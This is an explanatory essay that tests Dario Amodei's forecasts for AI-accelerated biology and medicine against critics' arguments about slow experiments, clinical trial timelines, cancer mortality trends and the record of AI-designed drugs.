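# Dario Amodei's predictions for biology and health in "Machines of Loving Grace", and how scientists answered them

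## What did Amodei predict, and on what reasoning?

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It describes how the world might look if advanced AI arrives and everything goes right. Its first and most detailed forecasts concern biology and medicine. Amodei expects AI to let researchers make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists alone would have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He thinks that by the end of this period medicine could have eliminated most cancer, brought nearly all infections under control, learned to prevent Alzheimer's disease, cured most mental illness and doubled the human lifespan to about 150 years.

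Before he worked on AI, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school. In neuroscience, he built probes for studying small groups of neurons. He then moved to Google Brain and later to OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He therefore knows laboratory work firsthand, but the career he lists includes no drug development, and he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease.

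Amodei also runs a company, Anthropic, that gains if people believe him. He wrote in the essay that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI, and that this was one reason Anthropic had said so little about them. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, reported that Anthropic had since paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person startup building AI tools for drug development, and had then launched a research product called Claude Science and its own drug discovery programme. In November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's share sale, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Doctors and biotech executives objected to the claim and to his making it in a pitch to investors, according to TechSpot's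 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

The 2024 essay is the better text to test because Amodei states his caveats in it. He warns that his list of forecasts is "not based on any rigorous methodology", and he fully expects to have got some details wrong. He wanted the list to convey how radical a change to expect, and hoped that a group of specialists would one day write a better version.

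### Powerful AI and the start of the clock

Amodei's entire forecast depends on what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can, including to order materials and direct experiments. It can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking questions when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

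Models in December 2026 meet parts of this definition. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had left unproved for decades, and they work for long stretches without help. But in June, Amodei still treated AI that meets the whole definition as something to come.

The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 but allowed that it could take much longer. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the whole list would come true 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between late 2031 and late 2036. His estimate of the start has since moved slightly later. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, he called it likely if the scaling laws (the regular gains in ability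 that come from more computing power) held for another year or two. On these later estimates, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038. He may even want powerful AI to arrive later. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him in September arguing that slowing down by "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

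Shorter public statements tend to omit the condition that powerful AI must come first. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, gives the forecast as curing most diseases within five to 10 years, and the investor video gives "less than a decade". Those timelines match the essay only if powerful AI is practically here already, or if the work takes less than the full ten years once it arrives.

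### What more intelligence can speed up

How much would a country of geniuses actually help? Amodei borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. In the same way one can ask how much faster a task goes when more or better thinking is applied and everything else stays as it was. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. They are high for some tasks and close to zero for others, and he names five things that hold them down:

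- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells and animals do not grow faster for a cleverer researcher, and many experiments have to follow one another, each building on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superhuman physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
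- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power lets one see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, trial requirements, habits and governments. His examples of technologies that worked, and that regulation or misplaced fear then held back, include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
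- The laws of physics set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip holds only so many transistors.

Amodei thinks the main limits on progress in biology are the speed of experiments, the shortage of clean data and the rules on clinical trials. He treats only the laws of physics as permanent and expects most other limits to loosen over time, because a clever enough researcher can find ways around them, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

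This puts him between two camps. He rejects the idea that a sufficiently smart machine would transform the world in days. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but gives this only a modest role because he expects the other factors to determine the pace of progress soon afterwards. He just as firmly rejects the view that slow experiments and institutions will prevent greater intelligence from achieving much. At an Anthropic event in June 2026, which Buntz covered, he said he basically agreed with the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, a well-known sceptic, about how much messier biology is than microchips. Unlike Lowe, he thinks AI can make sense of the mess, though he added, "We don't know for sure".

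The framework supplies no number. For that he turns to the history of biology.

### Why ten times

Amodei starts by estimating that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these together arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or for changing them precisely. His favourite example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Others are genome sequencing, new kinds of microscopy, optogenetics (controlling neurons with light), mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He argues that such tools matter so much because they overcome two persistent obstacles in biology, bad data and complexity, and that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

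He thinks the supply of these discoveries is limited by talent. If it were limited by long experiments or large budgets, more intelligence would not help much. He gives several reasons. Very few people make these discoveries, and often the same people make more than one, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took about another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often scrappy side efforts without heavy funding. He suspects that hundreds of discoveries remain to be made, and most do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at the same time.

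Amodei thinks powerful AI would supply the talent by acting as a virtual biologist. Besides analysing data, it would choose the questions, invent methods and tell people or robots which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He guesses that millions of virtual biologists would raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

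Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. More copies of the AI would allow more projects to run at once, but would not shorten the life of a mouse or the time it takes to build a microscope. Researchers also need a certain number of tries to learn what they cannot deduce, and that pace would require too many things to work the first time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because that would require more projects in parallel, without any of them having to go faster.

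The historical evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Skill could explain why the same people succeed repeatedly, but so could a system in which early success brings money, equipment and the best students. And when a discovery looks overdue in hindsight, it was at the time one of many leads, and someone would have had to test the ones that went nowhere too.

The estimate also depends on how much of progress comes from major discoveries. If they account for exactly half and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at today's rate, progress as a whole runs 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of it take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei reaches the full tenfold speedup only because he holds that the rest of progress mostly follows from the tools.

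In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described how Claude, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, found an unknown enzyme system beside a repeating pattern of DNA. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the researchers had set around 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and that they do not know what the system does or whether it has any use. The announcement soon caused controversy, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Work on CRISPR also began when somebody noticed odd repeats, but the 25 years that Amodei wants to compress came after that, and this early result does not yet show whether AI can shorten them.

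### From the laboratory to the patient

A discovery in biology is still a long way from a medicine. Researchers first pick a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it, often by binding to it. Designing a small protein to do this from scratch has historically taken months per target, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes the company's attempts to have Claude do it. Researchers then test the candidate in cells and animals, largely to see whether it is toxic. Trials in people have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety in a few people, Phase II looks for signs of benefit, and Phase III tests the benefit in large groups. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration for approval. Amodei says drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory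 pipeline, but he expects very effective ones to take about a year.

### The forecasts

The table lists his health forecasts and the reservation he attached to each. Incidence is the rate of new cases of a disease, and mortality is the rate of deaths from it.

| Area | Forecast for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | His hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may hold out; worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
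| Cancer | Most of it eliminated; incidence and mortality down by 95% or more | Probably the hardest disease to destroy fully; some rare cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Most of it prevented by embryo screening, and most existing cases cured by a successor to CRISPR | Conditions affecting a large share of the body's cells may come last |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very difficult to reverse |
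| Diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune and other ailments | Better treatment of most | Promises improvement, with no general cure |
| "Biological freedom" | People control their weight, appearance and reproduction | Equal access is an open question |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |
| Mental illness | Most of it cured, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress | Conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
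| Inherited risk of mental illness | Prevention through embryo screening | Many genes are involved, and screening might remove good traits too; controversial |
| Everyday troubles and ordinary experience | Less anger, anxiety and distraction; more moments of joy and insight | "Probably": the drugs or methods remain to be found |
| Poor countries | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest | Needs a huge effort in aid and politics; success not guaranteed |

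Some of Amodei's hedges matter much more than others. Some only allow for exceptions, such as a few rare cancers, but the one on lifespan concedes that it may be impossible to check the forecast by its deadline. His claims have also grown stronger. In 2024 he predicted better treatment for heart disease, and in the investor video he counted it among the diseases that would be a thing of the past.

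The predictions in the table rest on three claims, each of which could fail while the others hold. The first is that researchers would reach these results within 50 to 100 years without AI. If they would not have doubled the human lifespan by 2124, compressing that century of work will not double it either. The second is that AI would speed up discovery tenfold, which Amodei bases on his interpretation of how biology's major tools came about. The third is that treatments follow discoveries within a few years. If the regulatory pipeline takes its usual 7 to 8 years, a drug that enters it in the first year of the forecast period would reach patients in time, but one that enters in the fifth year would not.

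## Can faster discovery produce treatments just as fast?

Amodei accepts that experiments and trials involve a lot of waiting, but he expects treatments to follow discoveries within a few years. His critics think he underestimates the wait, though they disagree about where most of it happens.

### Slow cells and missing measurements

In an early reply, *Levers for Biological Progress* (November 2024), the biology writer and editor Niko McCarty called Amodei's vision inspiring but argued that many of the bottlenecks in biology are physical, and that computation alone will not remove them. Human cells divide about once a day. Cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, takes up to a week, and nearly every experiment in molecular biology depends on it. The DNA also costs about 10 cents a letter. That is down from about $20 in 2000, but the price has stayed flat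 or even risen since 2020. The DNA for one large protein therefore costs about $300. An AI could perhaps design a million such proteins overnight, but the DNA alone for testing them would cost $300 million.

Biologists also lack the measurements they would need to skip the experiments. *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. Nobody can predict whether it will make a working protein from a given plant gene. Larger organisms are even harder to predict. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal, because related proteins can fill in for a missing one. Most instruments measure a few kinds of molecule at a single moment, so they miss how a cell changes over time.

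Experiments also go wrong for reasons nobody thought to record. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organization FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his London laboratory. After six months, his team found that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. To discover this, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not have been there.

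Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) collects similar objections from people who run biotechnology companies. Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, expects AI to get stuck on questions that require "data that we can't scale". AlphaFold worked so well partly because biologists had spent decades filling a public database with clean protein structures, and most diseases have no comparable database. Jacob Kimmel, head of the longevity company NewLimit, says industrial robots still struggle with laboratory biology. Factory robots repeat the same movements, but lab work requires constant adjustment to faint signals and hands that engineers can't yet reproduce. Kimmel does think superintelligence combined with better hardware could make robotic laboratories more realistic.

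Amodei thinks people who raise this kind of objection mistake his virtual biologist for a tool that only analyses data. He expects it to invent its own methods and to design each round of experiments so that the next can concentrate on the questions that matter. McCarty's own examples partly support Amodei, because they take ingenuity, which Amodei expects AI to supply. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 for *E. coli*, and might replace it in cloning. A non-profit called E11 Bio hopes to map the wiring of a mouse brain for under $100 million, far less than an earlier estimate of $10 billion. McCarty agrees that AI would probably help, but he thinks better instruments have to come first, because without their data nobody can train a model that predicts what a cell will do.

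Amodei's AI can tell people what to do instead of using robots, but then the number of trained people limits the pace. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists. Unless that workforce grows or gets a lot of help from machines, a tenfold speedup would require researchers to learn roughly ten times as much from each experiment. That may be possible where they now run many poorly chosen experiments, but it is less plausible where the experiment consists of waiting for a mouse to get sick.

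Slow experiments limit how many ideas scientists can test, and McCarty, citing Rodriques, thinks this is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog will grow. A longer backlog does no harm if it helps laboratories choose better experiments, but the extra ideas can't lead to treatments until someone tests them.

### Why trials take years

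People who work closer to patients see the laboratory as the smaller problem. In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan says that drug developers rarely run short of interesting ideas, and that the enormous expense is in testing them. He has a stake in this view because he works at Noetik, a startup that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug, but he previously spent two and a half years on the earlier stages.

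Amodei admits that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he thinks weak drugs slow them down more. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to show that it does more good than harm. A drug that works really well should need a much smaller trial. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, though he says two months would arguably have been enough. He bases his figure of about one year per drug on this reasoning.

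COVID was a favourable case, though. People catch the disease quickly in a pandemic, so a vaccine trial soon has enough infections to compare those who got the vaccine with those who did not. For most diseases, it takes longer to gather enough cases.

Amodei returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that he expected trials to go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said "suppose it takes a year". The best-known criticism of the interview wrongly attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, though it is fair enough about his views, since his 2024 essay gives the same figure.

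Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, makes that criticism in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She argues that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well improve that. But researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, and wait for enough patients to reach the endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures.

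Her test case is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way. Drug results in these rats predict results in people so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% across diseases. The trials still typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. They are this large and long because they count broken bones, which are rare and unpredictable even among people at high risk. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, and Teslo attributes this mainly to the cost of the trials.

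This is a strong argument against the view that reliable drugs automatically get quick trials. It is weaker against Amodei, whose claim is about how much a drug helps, because a drug can be almost certain to work while helping only a little. A rough calculation shows how much the size of the benefit affects a trial. Suppose that 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and that researchers want a 90% chance of detecting the drug's benefit at the usual standard of statistical significance. A three-year trial needs about 6,300 people if the drug prevents 30% of fractures, but only about 450 if it prevents 90%. With the more effective drug, researchers could instead keep all 6,300 people and have their answer in about three months, provided the drug worked from the first day.

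Bones take time to strengthen, and side effects can take years to appear. A new drug may also have to beat existing ones, which have already made fractures rarer. So three months is far too optimistic for osteoporosis, but Amodei is right that a very large benefit would shorten many trials. Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she does not think this solves the general problem. A large benefit helps least when the endpoint itself takes years. For example, a trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to follow them for five years, however well the drug works.

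Slow trials also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based about 92% of its blood cancer approvals on early measurements, compared with only about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drugs while trials stay slow, Teslo expects the money to go to diseases where treatments can be assessed early, rather than to ageing and other slow conditions.

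### Would a smarter AI get around the trials?

One reader, commenting on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press, thought she was judging today's narrow systems, which propose molecules, rather than the AI Amodei describes, which would be at least as smart as the best researchers. Such an AI might build accurate simulations of the body or grow a patient's organs in a dish, and so learn a hundred times faster than any trial allows. If these methods gave 99% confidence that a cure would work in people, trials might take only a couple of years. The reader added that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after treatment, hardly anyone would insist on a 15-year study.

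Another commenter asked whether John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the last century, was a better drug discoverer than a mediocre pharmaceutical scientist today. The first reader answered that von Neumann helped invent the computer, and that computers have contributed to many drugs. That reply supports Amodei's broader point that intelligence finds new methods as well as using old ones better, but it offers less support for his timetable, because von Neumann's contribution to medicine took decades to arrive.

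The harder problem with the 99% is verifying it, because someone has to run trials to find out whether a simulation's predictions match what happens in people. Teslo describes this as a loop. Developers train most current AI systems for drug development on data from cells in dishes and from animals, which represent human biology imperfectly. Better models need human data, which comes from trials, so the models can improve only as fast as the trials run. She therefore wants many more small early trials, whose main purpose is to learn how a drug behaves in the body. Australia lets most of these trials start once an ethics committee has approved them, with only a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plan.

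In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei worries that AI will overwhelm regulators. He therefore wants the FDA and its European counterpart to decide now what evidence they would need before letting AI replace some of the slow steps in drug testing. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and which dose to try. It might also supply a synthetic control arm, a comparison group that researchers assemble from earlier patients' records so they can recruit fewer new patients. For treatments that work unexpectedly well, he wants more radical routes to early approval.

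Most of these ideas would make trials cheaper or let them start sooner. A synthetic control arm, for example, can substantially reduce the number of volunteers, but researchers still have to follow those who get the drug long enough to see what happens to them. Only one item on his list, the surrogate endpoint, directly shortens this wait. It is an earlier measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. In osteoporosis this could be bone density, which doctors can measure long before a patient breaks a hip.

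Teslo also wants better surrogates, but she doubts that a lack of intelligence has held them back. The effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint took 12 years, even though, she argues, the science was good enough. The trial data was scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that every competitor could then use, and the regulatory procedure was long and opaque. AI could find promising markers and analyse the pooled data, but companies would still have to share it first.

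The risk with surrogates is that a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. A commenter at Asimov Press worried that companies would end up advertising benefits that nobody had checked. Another participant would accept some drugs that do not work very well if the result was more drugs overall. That tradeoff looks better for a fatal disease with no treatment than for a common one that existing drugs already control.

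### More drugs, or sooner drugs

Speeding up one stage of a process helps only until the other stages take up most of the time. Jones (2025) builds an economic model of this limit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In this model, how much AI accelerates a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

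To see what this means for Amodei's forecast, suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and another 8 to get through trials, starting when powerful AI arrives. These numbers are only illustrative.

| What changes | Discovery | Trials | First new drug | Latest start that still delivers by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | Year 12 | None |
| Discovery is ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 8 years | Year 8.4 | Year 1.6 |
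| Trials take one year | 4 years | 1 year | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Both | 0.4 years | 1 year | Year 1.4 | Year 8.6 |

Tenfold faster discovery saves less than four years, and even instant discovery would leave the 8 years of trials. Cutting trials to one year would save seven years, even with no change in discovery. Most of the work that AI makes possible would fit within the forecast period only if both changes happened.

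Running projects in parallel does not change these dates. If a hundred teams work instead of ten, patients may eventually get ten times as many new drugs, but with 8-year trials the first still arrives in year 8.4. The extra drugs are valuable, especially if they treat different diseases. Testing them also requires more volunteers, and ten osteoporosis trials of the usual size would need 100,000 to 160,000 people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said he worried that the approval pipeline would jam.

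The wait matters even more when the first attempt fails, and Amodei expects researchers to need a few tries at each problem. In the example, a try with full-length trials takes 8.4 years, so researchers could complete only one in ten years, compared with seven if the trials took one year. The real difference is smaller because failures often show up before Phase III, and Teslo's quick early trials would reduce it further.

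Choosing better drug candidates and patients is another way to get more from the same trials. Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would count a fall to 70% as a success. Six drugs in twenty would then succeed instead of one, though no single trial would be shorter. He points to Artera AI, whose model helps predict which men with prostate cancer will benefit from a hormone-blocking treatment. The company trained the model on stored samples from old Phase III trials, and the FDA has approved it. But Mahajan admits it is not obvious that AI has yet brought wider benefits at the clinical stage.

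Even after approval, a treatment can take years to reach everyone who needs it. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine out to everyone, and that polio persists half a century after its vaccine. In the Works in Progress podcast *Hard Drugs*, Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani also follow a medicine beyond trials to manufacturing and delivery, looking for biological, data and economic limits along the way.

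### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

The trial record is still short but somewhat encouraging. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates that AI played a central part in discovering, designing or selecting. The analysts put their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with about 6% historically. The biggest gains come in Phases I and II, where a well-designed molecule is more likely to prove safe and show signs of working. The analysts estimate that AI could bring a drug to market about three years sooner, cutting the total time by 20% to 25%. About half of that reduction comes from the earliest stage of discovery, and faster recruitment and data analysis shorten the trials.

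The 10% figure is tentative. The analysis includes old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, and a drug that people have already taken for years is more likely to pass safety tests. There are also so few candidates that a handful of results could change the figure considerably. So far, the gain is smallest in the large late-stage trials that Teslo worries about.

Cutting three years from a process that usually takes 10 to 15 would be a big improvement for an industry in which the cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years. But a drug would still usually take 7 to 12 years, far longer than one year. In the summer of 2026, Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market.

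## How plausible are the forecasts for infections, cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness?

Amodei's forecasts require fast discovery, short trials, and goals that human researchers would have reached within 50 to 100 years anyway. For infections and cancer, he supports the last requirement by extending past trends. Alzheimer's and mental illness have no comparable record of progress, so there he relies on better tools to reveal the causes.

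### Infections

Medicine made enormous advances against infectious disease in the 20th century, and Amodei thinks it is not radical to expect researchers to "finish the job". He believes mRNA vaccines and similar technology point towards "vaccines for anything".

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making a protein from the germ. The patient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Developers can swap in new instructions quickly, but they first need to know which protein will produce lasting protection. Years of research on related coronaviruses gave them a good candidate for COVID from the start. HIV is much harder because it mutates so fast, and more than three decades of work had produced no licensed vaccine when Amodei wrote his essay. Some of the best vaccines against bacteria train the immune system on sugars in the germ's outer coat, but mRNA can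 encode only proteins. Powerful AI might well find better targets or other kinds of vaccine, but vaccines for "anything" are still a hope.

In a footnote, Amodei makes his main exception for fast-evolving germs, such as the drug-resistant strains that breed in hospitals. The exception is large, since the Global Burden of Disease project estimates that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021. Doctors need a steady supply of new antibiotics because bacteria keep evolving, but they hold the new ones in reserve to slow resistance. Companies therefore sell few of them and have little reason to develop more.

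Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still cannot get it, and she blames the economics of antibiotics, not the science. She may be underestimating the scientific obstacles, since by her own figure 97% of cures in mice fail in people. Still, if nobody will pay for the trials, finding more molecules like halicin will not help much.

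Eradicating a disease worldwide is harder than learning to prevent it, and Amodei says success depends on poverty and inequality. He is fairly optimistic because smallpox has been eradicated, and he puts polio and guinea worm at fewer than 100 cases a year each. His polio figure is right only for the wild virus. Strains descended from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine paralysed several hundred more people in 2023, mostly in places where too few children get vaccinated.

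Some inventions would make delivery easier. The two malaria vaccines that the World Health Organization recommends take four doses, and a single-dose vaccine would be much easier to give. Amodei also suggests releasing mosquitoes that carry a bacterium that stops them spreading disease, or wiping mosquitoes out with gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population. Either approach would require a few central decisions instead of millions of appointments. Some people will refuse vaccines whatever the technology. Amodei does not think it ethical to force them, and he expects most to accept vaccines eventually.

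### The cancer trend

Amodei writes that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2% a year for the last few decades, and that this pace puts human science on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He suggests that mortality and incidence could both fall by 95% or more.

Even if the 2% annual decline is right, mortality would take about 148 years to reach Amodei's 95% reduction. A steady percentage decline removes less each year because the death rate keeps shrinking. Mortality would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100.

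The cancer death rate in the United States has fallen by less than 2% a year. Adjusted for the age of the population, it fell by 1.0% a year from 1991 to 2001 and by 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023 (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, *Cancer statistics, 2026*). The total fall since the 1991 peak is 34% (American Cancer Society, *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*). The table shows what would happen if various rates of decline continued.

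| Yearly fall in the death rate | Total fall after 50 years | Total fall after 100 years | Years to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Amodei's figure) | 64% | 87% | 148 |
| 1.5% (all cancers, 2001–2023) | 53% | 78% | 198 |
| 4.1% (lung cancer, 2013–2023) | 88% | 98% | 72 |
| 0.6% (prostate cancer, 2012–2023) | 26% | 45% | 498 |

A century of decline at the recent rate would cut cancer mortality by 78%. If AI compressed that century of progress into ten years, it would be a major medical achievement and would justify Amodei's phrase "most cancer". But a 95% fall within a century requires a decline of about 3% a year, twice the recent rate.

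Siegel and colleagues credit the past decline in cancer mortality largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The share of Americans who smoke dropped from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and deaths from lung cancer have fallen especially fast. Faster laboratory research would not have produced that drop in smoking. But smoking still causes about 29% of US cancer deaths, and Amodei expects AI to help cure addiction. A drug that reliably got people off nicotine might prevent more cancer deaths than most cancer drugs do, though former smokers' risk takes years to fall.

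New treatments can change a trend abruptly. The death rate from melanoma, a skin cancer, was flat from 1988 to 2013, then fell by 5.9% a year until 2017 as drugs that help the immune system attack tumours reached patients. This is the kind of jump Amodei has in mind. But since 2017 the decline has slowed to 1.2% a year, so even this breakthrough did not keep the death rate falling quickly. Pancreatic cancer has had no such breakthrough. Its death rate rose slightly between 1996 and 2021, and only 13% of patients survive for five years.

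Trends in cancer incidence don't support Amodei's forecast. The rate of new cases has been stable in American men since 2014 and rising in American women since 1978. In *Cancer statistics, 2026*, an editorial on the same figures, Lara and Hershman (2026) point to rising breast cancer, especially in women under 50, and to more men being diagnosed with prostate cancer only at an advanced stage.

Incidence also depends on how hard doctors look for cancer. When blood tests for prostate cancer became widespread in the early 1990s, the recorded rate rose sharply because the tests found many cancers that had caused no symptoms. The Argument points out that the meaning of "curing cancer" isn't obvious, and that epidemiologists would count catching many cancers early as a big step towards it. But early detection can save lives without lowering incidence, because a tumour that doctors find and cure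 still counts as a new case.

To cut incidence by 95%, medicine would have to stop nearly all tumours from forming. The American Cancer Society estimates that at least 40% of US cases are potentially avoidable, for example if people smoked less, drank less and avoided excess weight. Preventing the rest would require new methods. Amodei is particularly excited about very selective drugs that would attack a cancer at its earliest stage and stop it from growing. There is some precedent, since doctors already prevent many bowel cancers and most cervical cancers by finding and removing growths before they turn malignant. Testing a preventive drug is slow, however, because researchers have to give it to many healthy people and wait to see who gets cancer.

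### Why cancer is harder than protein folding

Amodei's proof of principle for AI in biology is AlphaFold, which learned from decades of clean protein data. Transformer explains that cancer is a different sort of problem. AlphaFold always produced the same kind of answer, a three-dimensional shape, and biologists already had ways to check it. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, affecting different cell types and parts of the body. A treatment might be a small molecule, a living cell therapy or something else entirely, and there is no "Cancer Data Bank" to train on.

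Collecting one would be difficult. If a tumour stops responding to a drug, doctors can take a sample, but it contains only some of the tumour's cells, which may carry different mutations from the rest. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers cannot follow the same cell as it changes. They can watch cells in a dish, but they cannot see there how a tumour affects other organs. A breast tumour, for example, releases proteins that make distant organs more hospitable to its cells before it spreads.

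The problem may still be solvable, since a way to measure living cells without killing them is the sort of discovery Amodei expects from AI. But the contrast makes AlphaFold weak evidence about how long a cancer cure would take.

David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, likewise thinks AlphaFold solved only a small part of the work. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps a thousandth of the kind of problems his industry faces. Ricks also said that language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry, because they learn from human language. Lilly uses AlphaFold, and he expects progress to come from many more narrow models like it. His criticism of language models applies to the ones available in March 2026, while Amodei's forecast is about much better ones. His point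 about protein structure is harder to answer, because it would apply to a brilliant scientist as well.

Javorsky goes further and denies that a shortage of intelligence holds cancer research back. She is a physician who has run clinical trials and now works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned against the race to build superintelligence. She argues that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it can use. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of drugs approved each year has not kept up. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, about 20% of patients survived for five years, and 14 years later 21.9% did.

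Her evidence is weaker than it looks, because counting knowledge mostly means counting papers. Amodei's argument is about a handful of major discoveries, and a large number of ordinary papers need not include any. Her summary also describes cancer mortality as largely flat, which is hard to reconcile with a 34% fall. Even for oesophageal cancer, five-year survival rose from 5% in the mid-1970s to 22% in the latest figures.

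Javorsky is more persuasive about the quality of the data AI would learn from. She says that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate and that medical records exist mainly for billing. An AI that relies on this data will absorb its errors. A very capable AI might identify which findings look unreliable, but it would often have to repeat the experiment to be sure.

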